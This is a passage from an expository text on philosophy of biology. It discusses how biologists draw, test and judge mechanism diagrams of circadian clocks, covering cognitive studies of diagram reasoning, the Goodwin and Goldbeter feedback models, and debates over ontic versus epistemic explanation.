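Sheredos and Bechtel propose that the biologists began with several partial understandings, such as the results of particular experiments and their familiarity with the methods, and joined these into a single account by trying to put them in one figure. They doubt that the drafts record only a struggle with layout by people who already knew what they wanted to show. The group had finished its data graphs before it began the long work on the mechanism diagram, and it produced so many drawings that it clearly had no difficulty with drawing itself.

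Their second case comes from the same laboratory. Susan Cohen and colleagues discovered in 2014 that KaiA and KaiC are spread throughout the cell by day but gather at one end of it at night. Cohen's first draft of the diagram, dated 7 March, showed one bacterium split diagonally into day and night. By April there were two versions. One showed a single cell with day on the left, night on the right, and a curve across it for the changing amount of KaiC. So time ran in a line along the curve, but in a circle in the small drawing of KaiC's cycle at the centre. The other version had four cells arranged in a ring, one for each state of KaiC. The rest of the team preferred the ring, and they published it with some additions. Cohen still uses the single cell in talks.

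Paddock's group mostly removed detail and Cohen's mostly added it, but both groups kept a detail if it helped to convey their main claim. In *Sketching Biological Phenomena and Mechanisms*, Sheredos and Bechtel (2017) add that the final figures break some of the design principles that cognitive scientists recommend for clear visual communication. They suggest that the biologists judged each drawing by whether it conveyed the phenomenon or the mechanism.

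The drafts are only moderate evidence that drawing changed anyone's mind, because there are just two cases, both from one laboratory. The January figure may also have left out RpaA because the paper was then about something else, since Sheredos and Bechtel report that the group later widened the paper's scope. The April change is stronger evidence. The March drafts showed only that RpaA opposed the signal, while the April figure made a separate claim about each class of promoter. The biologists had to decide what RpaA did at each class before they could draw two versions, but we can't tell from dated drafts whether drawing prompted them to decide or they decided first and then drew the result.

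Psychological experiments offer some independent support. Bechtel describes a 1985 study by Chambers and Reisberg, who showed people a drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, but so briefly that they had time to see only one of the animals. When the participants tried to find the other in their mental image, none of them could, even with hints. When they drew the figure from memory and looked at their drawings, all of them found the other animal.

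Other results are less favourable to drawing. People can combine simple shapes into quite complex figures in their heads. In experiments by Anderson and Helstrup, participants who could use pencil and paper produced more figures, but the figures were no more likely to be creative. Verstijnen and colleagues found that drawing did help when the task involved changing the shapes themselves and the participants were trained in drawing. Together, these studies suggest that paper is most useful for seeing a figure in a new way or altering its parts, which is what revision involves. However, none of the participants was working on a scientific problem, so applying these results to biologists is a guess.

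### Whether a false diagram can be a success

Philosophers distinguish a how-possibly account, which describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, from a how-actually account, which describes the one that does. By 2005 it was clear that the 1998 and 2000 diagrams of the cyanobacterial clock were not how-actually accounts, but Sheredos and Bechtel still regard them as successes.

They call the reasoning behind such diagrams imaginative in four senses. It uses images, it is creative because it goes beyond the evidence, and it leaves some features free to vary while fixing others. It is also "fictive", meaning that the scientist need not believe the mechanism is real. The question marks in the 1998 diagram showed where readers were free to imagine different arrangements, including whether the Kai proteins interacted at all. The 2000 diagram removed that freedom, but readers could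 now imagine various ways for the clock's output to affect the parts that receive its input. On this view, research proceeds by repeatedly closing off some possibilities and opening up others. A diagram achieves "imaginative success" if it combines the known facts into a mechanism that could in principle produce the phenomenon.

The term "fictive" fits some of these cases badly. Ishiura and colleagues began with "We suggest", but then said that their four sets of data "all support" a model in which feedback on the *kai* genes generates the rhythm. This was a cautious claim about real bacteria, and it turned out to be wrong. Sheredos and Bechtel's description fits better when researchers draw several rival mechanisms on a whiteboard.

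Craver and Darden take a different view in their 2013 book *In Search of Mechanisms*. According to Sheredos and Bechtel, Craver and Darden value how-possibly accounts as heuristics that help scientists design experiments, which eventually lead to a how-actually account. On this view, a false diagram is useful to the extent that it helps scientists replace it.

Some of what Sheredos and Bechtel say supports Craver and Darden's view. They consider the 1998 diagram a success partly because it pointed to unknown parts for researchers to look for and suggested new experiments on known ones. Both help the search for the actual mechanism. If the diagram had led to no useful research, it would not have succeeded in this respect.

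They have a better argument in the drafts by Paddock's group. The biologists rejected the January figure because it left out a protein they knew was involved, and the March figures because they didn't specify what that protein did. The biologists could make both judgements without knowing whether the mechanism was real. So how-possibly diagrams have to meet a standard that doesn't depend on truth. A true diagram has to meet it too, because an account that leaves out known parts, or couldn't produce the phenomenon, can't be a how-actually account.

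This shows that coherence is a separate standard, which Craver and Darden don't need to deny, but not that meeting it is worth much by itself. The April figure was coherent, and it probably included a route from the clock to the genes that doesn't exist. Biologists had good reason to want a coherent figure, because experimenters could test it and find the mistake. But few of them would have spent months on it if they hadn't also hoped it was true.

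## Checking that the drawn mechanism would produce the phenomenon

A mechanism diagram doesn't by itself show that its parts would produce the phenomenon, because nothing in it moves. Readers of the 1990 diagram of the fly clock could work out that PER would build up and then fall, but not whether it would keep rising and falling for weeks or settle at a constant level within a few days. Biologists can check a diagram by tracing the mechanism's steps in their heads, or by turning it into equations and calculating what the parts would do.

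### Running through a diagram in the head

The psychologist Mary Hegarty uses the term "mental animation" for working out movement from a static diagram. In experiments published in 1992, she showed people a drawing of a weight hanging from ropes and pulleys, with a sentence about how one part would move when somebody pulled the free end of the rope. They judged whether the sentence was true. One can work this out by following the rope from the free end through each pulley in turn. Participants took longer to judge sentences about parts later in this sequence. Their eye movements showed that they looked at the part in question and the parts before it, but not at those after it.

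In *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation*, Hegarty concludes that people infer the movements of a pulley system's parts one by one, in causal order, even though the parts of a real system all move at once. If people pictured the whole system moving at once, they should need about the same time to work out how each part moves.

Hegarty and Sims (1994), in *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning*, gave the same task to 33 students. Half the sentences described a movement, and the other half described a fixed relation, such as the lower pulley being attached to the weight. These are the average times for correct answers about one of the two pulley systems:

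| Position of the part in the chain | Sentence about movement | Sentence about a fixed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 7.1 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Middle | 8.7 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| End | 11.1 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

Position made a clear difference only when the students had to infer a movement, so the extra time can't have come from difficulty finding the later parts in the drawing.

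Accuracy depended on spatial ability, which Hegarty and Sims measured with a paper-folding test. High scorers made errors on less than 3 per cent of all sentences. For this pulley system, low scorers were wrong about movements 2 per cent of the time at the beginning of the chain, 8 per cent in the middle and 42 per cent at the end, where guessing would have produced 50 per cent errors. Both groups took about the same time, which suggests they used the same method but the low scorers used it less accurately.

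Blackwell, Jansen and Marriott (2000), in *Restricted Focus Viewer*, repeated Hegarty's 1992 experiment with 11 participants, who saw a blurred diagram and moved a small window of sharp focus over it with a mouse. Participants spent over 90 per cent of their viewing time on the part they were asked about and the parts before it in the chain. This figure slightly overstates their preference for those parts, because a part at the end of the chain has almost nothing after it to look at. But errors and response times also increased for parts later in the chain, as they had in 1992.

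In *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, Hegarty attributes the errors to limited memory for intermediate results. Her computer simulation of reasoning about a simple two-pulley system inferred every movement when it could hold four items in memory, but stopped partway when it could hold only three. She also reports that people with low spatial ability made fewer errors if they wrote notes on the diagram. However, they chose whether to make notes, so those who did may have been better at the task anyway.

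### Why this fails for a clock

Pulleys suit mental animation because the reader only has to work out which way each part moves, and a conclusion about one pulley still holds when the reader gets to the next. In the fly clock, PER alters the transcription that produced it, so a reader who reaches the end of the loop has to go back and revise the first step, then the second, and so on indefinitely. In the cell, all the steps also happen at once, and the speed of each depends on amounts that the others are changing.

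The size of an effect matters as well as its direction. An inhibition arrow means that more PER leads to less transcription, but doubling PER might cut transcription by a third or almost stop it. The loop might settle to a steady level in the first case and oscillate in the second.

According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Roles of Diagrams in Computational Modeling of Mechanisms* (2013), for most of the twentieth century biologists explaining how a mechanism's parts worked together usually proposed a simple sequence of operations, which they could check by imagining it. By the last decades of the century, they were studying many mechanisms with nonlinear operations and interactions too complex to keep track of in their heads, so they turned to computational models.

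### Diagrams as locality aids

A modeller who starts from a diagram has to write one equation for each quantity that changes. In 2012 Jones and Wolkenhauer argued that diagrams help with this because they are locality aids, which "group together information that is used together". Jones (2014) adds that they meant the claim to cover explanations that use laws as well as those that describe mechanisms. Larkin and Simon made a similar point about the pulley problem, where each step of the solution used information from one place in the drawing.

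Bechtel and Abrahamsen's first example is a model that Goodwin published in 1963, when nobody knew any of the parts of a circadian clock. He based it on the genes that bacteria use to digest lactose. In his diagram, a gene produces mRNA (X), which produces an enzyme (Y), which produces a repressor (Z) that inhibits the gene. All three substances also decay.

```
         +------ represses -------+
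         v                        |
 gene --k1--> X --k2--> Y --k3--> Z
              |         |         |
              v         v         v
              k4        k5        k6   (decay)
```

The numbers k1 to k6 set how fast each operation goes. To write the equation for Y, the modeller looks at the arrows around Y. The k2 arrow adds to it and the k5 arrow takes away from it, so the rate at which Y changes, dY/dt, is k2·X − k5·Y. The other two equations follow in the same way:

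```
dX/dt = k1/(1 + Zⁿ) − k4·X
dY/dt = k2·X − k5·Y
dZ/dt = k3·Y − k6·Z
```

The k3 arrow also touches Y but does not appear in Y's equation, because Y is an enzyme and making Z does not use it up. If the arrow meant that Y turned into Z, the equation would need another loss term, −k3·Y. The mosquito diagram also left unclear whether one thing produced another or turned into it. A modeller has to decide which is meant in order to write the equations, even though a reader of the diagram can overlook the difference.

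In the first equation, n is the Hill coefficient, which sets how steeply repression increases with the amount of repressor. Biologists can treat it roughly as the number of repressor molecules that have to act together. Goodwin ran the equations on an analogue computer and concluded that the loop would keep oscillating when n was 2 or 3. In 1968 Griffith ran them on a digital computer and found that the loop needed a much larger n to keep oscillating. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report his limit as 9, but *The Goodwin Model*, a mathematical study of the same equations, gives 8.

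### Why three steps need an n above 8

A short calculation shows where the 8 comes from. If X, Y and Z all decay at the same rate, the loop has a steady state in which the cell makes each substance exactly as fast as it decays. Goldbeter (2002) describes the usual test, which is to work out whether a very small disturbance from this state dies out or grows. Here the disturbance is a slight swing in Z above and below its steady level, which we can follow once round the loop.

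1. Repression turns every rise in Z into a fall in transcription, which shifts the swing by half a cycle. To sustain itself, the swing has to arrive back in step, so the other three steps must delay it by another half cycle, or 180 degrees. With equal decay rates, each step contributes 60 degrees.
2. Each step also shrinks the swing, because a substance that takes time to build up and decay smooths out changes in its supply. In percentage terms, a linear step that delays a swing by an angle θ multiplies its size by cos θ. Since cos 60° = ½, the three steps together leave ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛ of the swing.
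3. Repression must therefore make the swing more than eight times larger for it to grow. When Z rises by 1 per cent, transcription falls by n × Zⁿ/(1 + Zⁿ) per cent. The fraction is always less than 1, so the fall is always less than n per cent, and n has to be greater than 8.

If n is 2, a 1 per cent swing in Z changes transcription by less than 2 per cent and comes back as less than a quarter of 1 per cent, so the disturbance dies out. If n is 10 and there is plenty of repressor, the same swing can come back as almost 1.25 per cent. The swing then grows, but transcription can't fall below zero or exceed its maximum rate, so the loop settles into a regular cycle. Unequal decay rates make oscillation harder, because the three steps then leave less than an eighth of the swing.

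Goodwin's diagram is the same whether n is 10 or 2, but the system works as a clock when n is 10 and settles at a constant level when n is 2. A reader therefore can't tell from the arrows alone which it will do.

Griffith thought such large values unrealistic and concluded that a single gene product acting on its gene could never "give rise in practice to undamped oscillations". Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that he could judge this only because n referred to something in the mechanism, the number of molecules acting together on a gene. Biologists know roughly how large that number is likely to be. Nobody would have had grounds for rejecting 9 or 10 if n had been just a number chosen to fit a curve.

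### Goldbeter's model of the fly clock

Griffith's conclusion cast doubt on the feedback loop that Hardin and his colleagues proposed in 1990, in which one gene product also acted on its own gene. In *A Model for Circadian Oscillations in the Drosophila Period Protein (PER)*, Goldbeter (1995) tested whether that loop could oscillate with realistic values. According to Leloup (1998), biologists had already found that the phosphorylation of PER also follows a daily rhythm. Goldbeter therefore included forms of PER with zero, one or two phosphates, and assumed that only the form with two could enter the nucleus.

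His diagram has five quantities that change: *per* mRNA (M), the three forms of PER in the cytoplasm (P0, P1 and P2) and PER in the nucleus (PN). In simplified form it looks like this:

```
 per gene --> M --> P0 <--> P1 <--> P2 <--> PN
     ^        |                     |       |
     |        v                     v       |
     |      decay                 decay     |
     +------------- represses --------------+
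```

Each arrow became a term in the equations. The Physiome Project's *A model for circadian oscillations in the Drosophila period protein (PER)* gives the equations in full.

| Operation | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription, repressed by nuclear PER | vs·KIⁿ/(KIⁿ + PNⁿ) | Adds to M |
| Breakdown of mRNA | vm·M/(Km + M) | Subtracts from M |
| Translation | ks·M | Adds to P0 |
| Adding the first phosphate | V1·P0/(K1 + P0) | Moves PER from P0 to P1 |
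| Removing it | V2·P1/(K2 + P1) | Moves PER from P1 to P0 |
| Adding the second phosphate | V3·P1/(K3 + P1) | Moves PER from P1 to P2 |
| Removing it | V4·P2/(K4 + P2) | Moves PER from P2 to P1 |
| Entering the nucleus | k1·P2 | Moves PER from P2 to PN |
| Leaving the nucleus | k2·PN | Moves PER from PN to P2 |
| Breakdown of PER | vd·P2/(Kd + P2) | Subtracts from P2 |

The equation for P2 is the longest to write, but the diagram makes it easy. P2 gains PER from P1 and from the nucleus, and loses it to P1, to the nucleus and to breakdown, so there are five terms:

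```
dP2/dt = V3·P1/(K3 + P1) + k2·PN
         − V4·P2/(K4 + P2) − k1·P2 − vd·P2/(Kd + P2)
```

Together the equations contain 18 fixed numbers that the arrows don't show. A version of the model in Antimony, a language for describing biochemical systems, lists many of Goldbeter's values. For example, PER enters the nucleus at a rate of 1.9 per hour and leaves at 1.3 per hour, and its breakdown can't exceed 0.95 micromolar per hour, however much PER there is. Goldbeter set n at 4 and KI, the amount of nuclear PER that halves transcription, at 1 micromolar. If nuclear PER doubles from 1 to 2 micromolar, transcription falls from half its maximum rate to 1/(1 + 2⁴) of it, or about 6 per cent.

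Running the model with these values shows two things that nobody could have learned from the arrows. First, the model oscillates indefinitely in a limit cycle, which means that after a small disturbance it returns to a cycle of the same size and period. Second, the mRNA peaks several hours before the total amount of PER, as it does in flies.

However, the rhythm occurs only if the maximum rate of PER breakdown is between two critical values, according to Goldbeter's summary of his results, which accompanies the model in the CellML library. There are similar limits on how fast PER enters the nucleus. *Modeling the molecular regulatory mechanism of circadian rhythms in Drosophila* (2000) reports the same kind of restriction for a later model of the fly clock.

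Goldbeter also suggested that Konopka's mutants might have abnormal periods because their PER breaks down at a different rate. On this hypothesis, which he called tentative, the same diagram describes both normal and mutant flies, and only the breakdown rate differs.

### How Goldbeter's loop gets by with less repression

Goldbeter's model can oscillate with an n of 4, half of what Goodwin's loop requires, partly because of how its molecules break down. In Goodwin's model, doubling the amount of a substance doubles its rate of decay, which quickly pulls the amount back towards its steady level. In Goldbeter's, breakdown depends on enzymes that can become overloaded. With 0.2 micromolar of P2, PER breaks down at 0.95 × 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2), or 0.475 micromolar per hour. With 0.4 micromolar, the rate is about 0.633, so doubling the amount speeds up breakdown by only a third. PER can therefore build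 up much further before breakdown catches up with production. This magnifies slow swings, so less magnification has to come from repression. Bechtel and Abrahamsen credit these extra nonlinearities with making the oscillation possible at realistic values.

The other reason is that the loop has more steps. In a loop of four equal linear steps, each has to delay the swing by only 45 degrees, and together they reduce it to (cos 45°)⁴, or a quarter, of its original size. The minimum n falls from 8 to 4, and with five steps it is about 2.9. Goldbeter's steps are not all linear and some run in both directions, so these limits don't apply exactly to his model. But they illustrate his conclusion that adding several phosphates to PER introduces delays, which make negative feedback more likely to produce oscillations.

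The successful simulation showed only that the mechanism was possible, as with the two rival models of the cyanobacterial clock. The model's diagram is incomplete because it leaves out TIM, CLK and CYC, all of which the fly clock needs, and the P-bodies that delay translation. The extra phosphates supplied enough delay in the model, but in the fly some of the delay comes from other sources.

### Using the diagram and the model together

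Bechtel and Abrahamsen call an explanation of this kind a dynamic mechanistic explanation. Like any mechanistic explanation, it identifies the parts and operations, but it also uses a computational model to show how they behave together over time. On this view, recomposing a mechanism such as the fly clock takes both a diagram and a model. The diagram shows how the parts are connected, but a model is needed to determine whether they would work as a clock. The model helps explain the clock only once someone has matched its variables to parts of the organism.

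Researchers studying the mammalian clock go back and forth between diagram and model. In 2003 Leloup and Goldbeter published a diagram of the clock and a model of 16 equations based on it. The diagram had an arrow from light to the transcription of *Per*, so they simulated day and night by switching the maximum rate of that transcription between a high value and a low one. The model then responded to light differently at different times of day, much as mammals do.

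Leloup and Goldbeter also used the model to study a disorder in which people fall asleep at about 7 p.m. and wake at about 3 a.m. Geneticists had traced the disorder in some families to a mutation that affects how PER gains phosphate. Leloup and Goldbeter found the arrow for that step, changed the step's rate in the model and reproduced the characteristics of the disorder.

The diagram contained two feedback loops, one through PER and one through BMAL1, the mammalian counterpart of CYC, but it didn't show whether the second could oscillate without the first. In another simulation, they set the production of PER to zero, and the oscillation stopped. When they then increased the production of BMAL1, the oscillation returned with a period of about 19 hours. So the second loop could oscillate on its own in the model, though not necessarily in a mouse.

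### Whether the model does all the explaining

A critic could say that the equations explain the phenomenon in these cases and that the diagram is a convenience. The equations include every relation the arrows represent, so anyone could redraw the diagram from them. They also distinguish one thing producing another from one thing turning into another, which the arrows don't, and only the equations show that the mechanism oscillates.

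But equations can describe a rhythm without explaining it. The formula cos(2πt/24), with t in hours, gives a perfect 24-hour oscillation, but it doesn't explain why the rhythm occurs or predict what would happen in a fly without PER. Goldbeter's equations do both, because M stands for *per* mRNA and vd for the maximum rate at which the fly can break down PER. Biologists get this information by taking the mechanism apart, and a model without it would explain no more than the cosine does.

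This reply shows that the model needs a mechanism, but not that the mechanism has to be drawn, since a list of definitions could connect the same variables to the same parts. As with the binding-change model, the case for a drawing is mainly practical. Someone who knows which step a mutation affects can find that step much faster on Leloup and Goldbeter's diagram than in 16 equations, and can see at once what else that step affects. The critic is right that the drawing is a convenience, but the model could not explain the clock without the parts and operations that the drawing represents.

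Synthetic biology, in which researchers build new mechanisms into living cells, offers an example of how much a model's behavior can depend on its parameter values. In 2008 Stricker and his colleagues designed an artificial clock for the bacterium *E. coli*, based partly on the fly clock. They drew a diagram and derived a model from it, but the model oscillated only for a limited range of parameter values. They then used the diagram as a blueprint to put the genes into bacteria, and the bacteria oscillated under almost every condition they tried.

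The mathematics was correct, so the group went back to the diagram and looked for processes in the cell that it had left out. They added steps for proteins folding, joining together and binding to DNA, and wrote new equations. The new model behaved much like the bacteria, and the group concluded that the delays from the added steps kept the clock going.

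## Judging whether a diagram explains, and how much detail it needs

A biologist can ask whether a mechanism diagram explains a rhythm even when the diagram fits the evidence and a model based on it oscillates. Philosophers who agree that biologists explain by describing mechanisms give different answers, partly because they disagree about what an explanation is.

### Explanations in the world and explanations on paper

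On the ontic view ("ontic" means "concerning what exists"), the explanation of a phenomenon is the mechanism itself. PER's feedback on its own gene explains the fly's daily rhythm, and did so long before anyone knew about it. A diagram only describes this explanation. On the epistemic view ("epistemic" means "concerning knowledge"), explaining is something people do with representations such as diagrams, sentences and equations.

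*The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (Craver, 2014) defends the ontic view by separating several uses of "explain". We can say that a lecturer explains how nerve cells produce electrical impulses, that equations explain it, or that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains it. But it would be odd to say the lecturer and the ions explain it together, because the lecturer informs an audience while the ions produce the impulse. Craver thinks a theory of explanation has to start from what the ions do. Otherwise it is hard to make sense of the ordinary idea that some phenomena have explanations nobody will ever discover.

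Bechtel and Abrahamsen hold the epistemic view. They point out that many mechanisms operated long before scientists used them to explain anything. And a scientist who proposes a mechanism that doesn't exist has still offered an explanation, though an incorrect one.

Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, also argue that the ontic view can't account for general explanations. Medical researchers want to explain heart disease in general, so they study many hearts and produce models that leave out what is peculiar to each. But every actual mechanism is a particular thing in a particular place, so if explanations are mechanisms, as the ontic view holds, they can't be general. A defender of this view could reasonably reply that a general model describes what many particular mechanisms have in common, but then the generality belongs to the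 model.

Another version of the epistemic view also covers the phenomenon being explained. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich calls it "eikonic", from the Greek word for an image. *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016) argues that scientists explain, in the first instance, a particular representation of the phenomenon. For example, Konopka and Benzer's actograms use 19-hour rows for the short-period fly, so a reader is likely to ask what keeps its rhythm so steady. If the rows were 24 hours long, the reader would be more likely to ask why the fly's clock runs fast.

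### A correct diagram nobody can follow, and a clear one that is wrong

Suppose a diagram showed every molecule that contributes to the circadian clock, with thousands of correct arrows, and no reader could follow it. On the ontic view, this diagram describes the explanation accurately and fails only to communicate it. Craver compares it to a faultless lecture that confuses students because they lack the background. He cites Hegarty's work on how even simple machines can easily overload people's reasoning, and concludes that the limits of the human mind can't be limits on what counts as an explanation. On the epistemic view, the diagram explains nothing until somebody finds a way to use it, perhaps by running it as a simulation.

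Craver imagines a lecturer who gives a clear but false account of nerve impulses, teaching that black holes inside the cell produce them. The students follow the lecture and repeat it correctly in the exam, but they have only "the illusion of understanding" nerve impulses. On the epistemic view, the lecturer has given an explanation, but a bad one because it is false.

The 1998 diagram of the cyanobacterial clock is a real case of this kind. Biologists could follow it easily and used it for seven years. An ontic philosopher would say it never explained the rhythm, and an epistemic philosopher would say it was an explanation that turned out to be wrong, but neither would recommend keeping it after 2005.

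### Whether the two views can be combined

In 2013 the philosopher Phyllis Illari proposed that a good explanation has to meet two requirements. According to van Eck, in *Reconciling ontic and epistemic constraints on mechanistic explanation, epistemically*, it must describe a mechanism in the world, and it must let people understand how that mechanism works. Van Eck adds that researchers can do neither until they have found out what role each component plays.

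Wright and van Eck later denied that a middle ground exists. They argue that requiring an explanation to describe the mechanism accurately already treats the explanation as a description, as the epistemic view does. They also object to Illari's suggestion that philosophers stop asking what explanations are and ask only what makes them good. They say this would be like trying to sort good apples from bad ones without first knowing what apples are.

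They are right that the definitions conflict, but people who judge diagrams don't have to choose between them. A diagram is a representation on either view, and both sides want it to be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Craver and Illari helped write also lists intelligibility among the norms for explanations. Hochstein argues in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that many disputes in this field arise because people fail to separate questions about mechanisms, representations of mechanisms, and explanations.

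The choice of view does matter when accuracy and clarity conflict. Craver treats how to draw a diagram as a separate question, which comes after the question of what explains what. On the epistemic view, a diagram that readers can't use fails to explain.

### Ways a diagram can fall short

In their 2013 book, Craver and Darden describe three vices of mechanism schemas, which can be superficial, incomplete or incorrect.

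A superficial schema, such as a box labelled "clock" with an arrow to "24-hour rhythm", redescribes the phenomenon without showing what is inside the mechanism. A superficial account can still be precise. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how easily sodium and potassium pass through a nerve cell's membrane at different voltages. Craver points out that the equations were surprisingly accurate, but that Hodgkin and Huxley acknowledged the equations did not explain how the membrane changed. Explaining this required the discovery of channels that open and close as the voltage changes.

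An account can also predict successfully without being explanatory. In one of Craver's examples, a nerve cell C drives two others, A and B, which don't influence each other. A scientist could predict A's activity quite well from B's, but it would be a mistake to draw an arrow from B to A.

An incomplete schema is called a mechanism sketch. Craver's example is an account of memory as encoding, storage and retrieval, with no precise idea of how or where the brain does them. The account may be true, but it is shallow. When researchers find out what happens inside one of its boxes, such as storage, they can answer more questions about what would happen if something inside were different.

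An incorrect schema describes a mechanism that might have produced the phenomenon but doesn't. Doctors once thought emotional stress caused gastric ulcers, which was possible, but the cause turned out to be a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. A how-possibly diagram may be an "imaginative success" in Sheredos and Bechtel's sense, but a how-actually diagram has to show the mechanism that actually produces the phenomenon.

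This standard has to allow some inaccuracy, because scientists knowingly simplify. For example, a model of a nerve cell may treat its long fibre as a perfect cylinder. Craver therefore suggests the standard of "how-actually within the limits of idealization". He argues that simplifications like the cylinder make it easier to see something true about the mechanism, while putting black holes in the cell would not. However, he doesn't say exactly where the limits are, and he leaves the question of how a partly false model conveys truths to theories of reference.

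A diagram can also be true and contain too much. People with yellow fingers often get lung cancer, but yellow fingers don't belong in a diagram of how the cancer develops. The older view of explanation as derivation from laws doesn't rule them out, because a valid argument stays valid when somebody adds an irrelevant premise.

### Mapping a diagram onto a mechanism

In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver proposed a test for whether a model goes beyond describing the phenomenon. They called it the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it in full, and it has two parts:

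- The variables in the model correspond to components, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism.
- The dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the components.

Goldbeter's equations for the fly clock pass Kaplan and Craver's test, but the cosine formula for a 24-hour rhythm fails it. They wrote the test for models in neuroscience, but it extends easily to mechanism diagrams, where the shapes must stand for parts or their states and the arrows must stand for what the parts do to one another.

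According to the encyclopedia entry, 3M requires only that a model include some details of the mechanism, since a model that reveals nothing about the mechanism can't explain how the mechanism works. Critics have often taken 3M to require every detail, but the entry rejects this reading.

In *Model and World*, a doctoral dissertation that Craver supervised, Povich (2017) argues that even the mapping requirement is too strong and that a model need only carry information about what explains the phenomenon. The difference could matter for a phase response curve, which shows how far light shifts an animal's clock at each time of day. Neither axis stands for a part of the clock, so the curve seems to fail the mapping requirement as an explanation of the clock's mechanism. Yet it carries some information about that mechanism, which must produce the shifts the curve shows. If this were enough, almost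 any good phenomenon diagram would count as a partial explanation of the mechanism behind it. The mapping requirement is more useful because it distinguishes the curve from a diagram of the clock.

### A mammalian clock drawn around three sites

Diagrams of the mammalian clock usually show each gene and protein separately, so they have become crowded as biologists have found more genes and proteins. In 2005 Hiroki Ueda and his colleagues in Japan studied 16 genes that are either part of the clock or controlled by it. They looked for the short DNA sequences that control these genes and found that three kinds were important. They could then redraw the clock around these three kinds of sequence, with the genes and proteins as connections between them.

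| Kind of site | When genes with this site tend to be most active | Proteins that activate at the site | Proteins that repress at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| E/E′ box | Morning | CLOCK and BMAL1 | PER and CRY |
| D box | Daytime | DBP and related proteins | E4BP4 |
| RRE | Night | ROR proteins | REV-ERB proteins |

The group found roles for E/E′ boxes in nine of the genes, D boxes in seven and RREs in six. These add up to 22, so some of the 16 genes have more than one kind of site.

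The redrawing made two timing patterns easier to see. At E/E′ boxes and RREs, the repressors peak before the activators, which delays transcription. At D boxes, the repressor and activator each peak when the other is at its lowest, so their effects reinforce each other and transcription swings strongly between high and low.

Ueda reduced the diagram further, to two motifs, or simple patterns of connection. One is a delayed negative feedback loop, in which E/E′ boxes help drive production of CRY1, which later represses their activity. The other is a ring of three repressions. In the sketch below, each protein comes from a gene with the site on its left and represses genes with the site on its right. The first and last sites are the same.

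```
E/E′ box --REV-ERB--| RRE --E4BP4--| D box --PER--| E/E′ box
```

A rise in activity at E/E′ boxes produces more REV-ERB, which lowers activity at RREs. This reduces E4BP4, so activity at D boxes rises and produces more PER, which lowers activity at E/E′ boxes. Because the initial rise leads to a fall at the same boxes, the ring as a whole is a negative feedback loop.

Biologists call such a ring a repressilator, after a circuit that Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built in *E. coli* in 2000. They arranged three repressor genes, none of them part of a natural clock, so that each repressed the next. The bacteria oscillated with periods of a few hours.

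### What the motifs gain and lose

We can use the ring to ask what difference the arrangement makes, whatever the molecules are. Goodwin's loop has only one repression, which has to magnify a small disturbance more than eight times, so its steepness, n, must be above 8. In a ring of three equal repressions, each has to magnify the disturbance only slightly more than twice, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so with equal decay rates an n of just over 2 can be enough. The repressions in a real cell are not equal, but the comparison shows why spreading repression around a loop makes oscillation easier. This would be harder to notice in a diagram crowded with the names of 16 genes.

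A motif can also suggest an experiment. In 2011 Ueda's group tested the delayed feedback loop in cells that lacked both *Cry* genes and had no rhythm. Restoring *Cry1* brought the rhythm back only if its expression was delayed enough, and a longer delay made the clock run slower.

But the motifs leave out details that biologists need for other questions. The three-site diagram and the ring both show only the control of transcription, so neither has an arrow for the phosphorylation of PER, the step that Leloup and Goldbeter changed to simulate the inherited sleep disorder. The ring also can't explain why the clock's cycle takes 24 hours, since the same ring in *E. coli* completes a cycle in only a few hours.

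Both reduced diagrams still meet the mapping requirement, but their marks stand for more than those in a standard diagram. "D box" stands for a kind of sequence found on several genes, and the line from it to the E/E′ box stands for the combined effect of more than one PER protein. A reader who takes "D box" for a single place on the DNA would misunderstand the diagram, even though every connection in it is real.

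### Whether more detail is better

In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), Arnon Levy and Bechtel argued that diagrams like Ueda's explain partly because they leave out detail. Mechanists had always said that organization matters, but had tended to emphasize the specifics of parts and operations. Levy and Bechtel held that scientists often understand one kind of organization, the pattern of causal connections, better when they ignore those specifics and treat the mechanism as a graph of points and arrows.

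Their example comes from research on network motifs such as the feedforward loop. In one version, X switches on Y, and Z switches on only when both X and Y are present. Suppose Y takes ten minutes to build up. If X appears for five minutes, Z never switches on. If X appears for half an hour, Z switches on after ten minutes and switches off as soon as X disappears. The loop therefore does not respond to brief signals, whether X, Y and Z are proteins in a bacterium or components on a circuit board.

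Levy and Bechtel contrasted this with a view they found in other mechanists, that an explanation improves as scientists add detail. Mazviita Chirimuuta later called this view "the more details the better" and argued that some models in neuroscience explain because they leave details out. Hochstein describes her example, models of computations that many different neural circuits perform. Such a model explains a circuit's behavior by showing that the behavior is an efficient way to encode information. It doesn't break the circuit into parts, and adding the biological details of one circuit wouldn't improve the explanation.

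In 2020 Craver and Kaplan replied that they had never held this view. They claim that more *relevant* detail is better, other things being equal, and that irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse. Which details are relevant depends on what needs explaining, which they state as a contrast between what happens and some alternative. If the question is why the clock oscillates instead of settling at a constant level, the identity of the three repressors in the ring is irrelevant as long as they act with the right steepness and timing. If the question is why one family falls asleep at 7 p.m. instead of 11, the phosphorylation of PER is relevant and a diagram without it is inadequate.

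This answers the charge about detail for its own sake. But a theory of explanation also needs a criterion for which details are relevant, and Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have not yet supplied one. The usual test is to change a component and see whether the phenomenon changes, but this counts too many things as relevant. Cutting off a cell's supply of ATP would stop its clock, yet clock diagrams leave out the mitochondria that produce ATP. Craver's fuller test also requires that changing the phenomenon change the component. This helps exclude background conditions but is hard to apply to a clock, because resetting the clock also changes much of what it controls.

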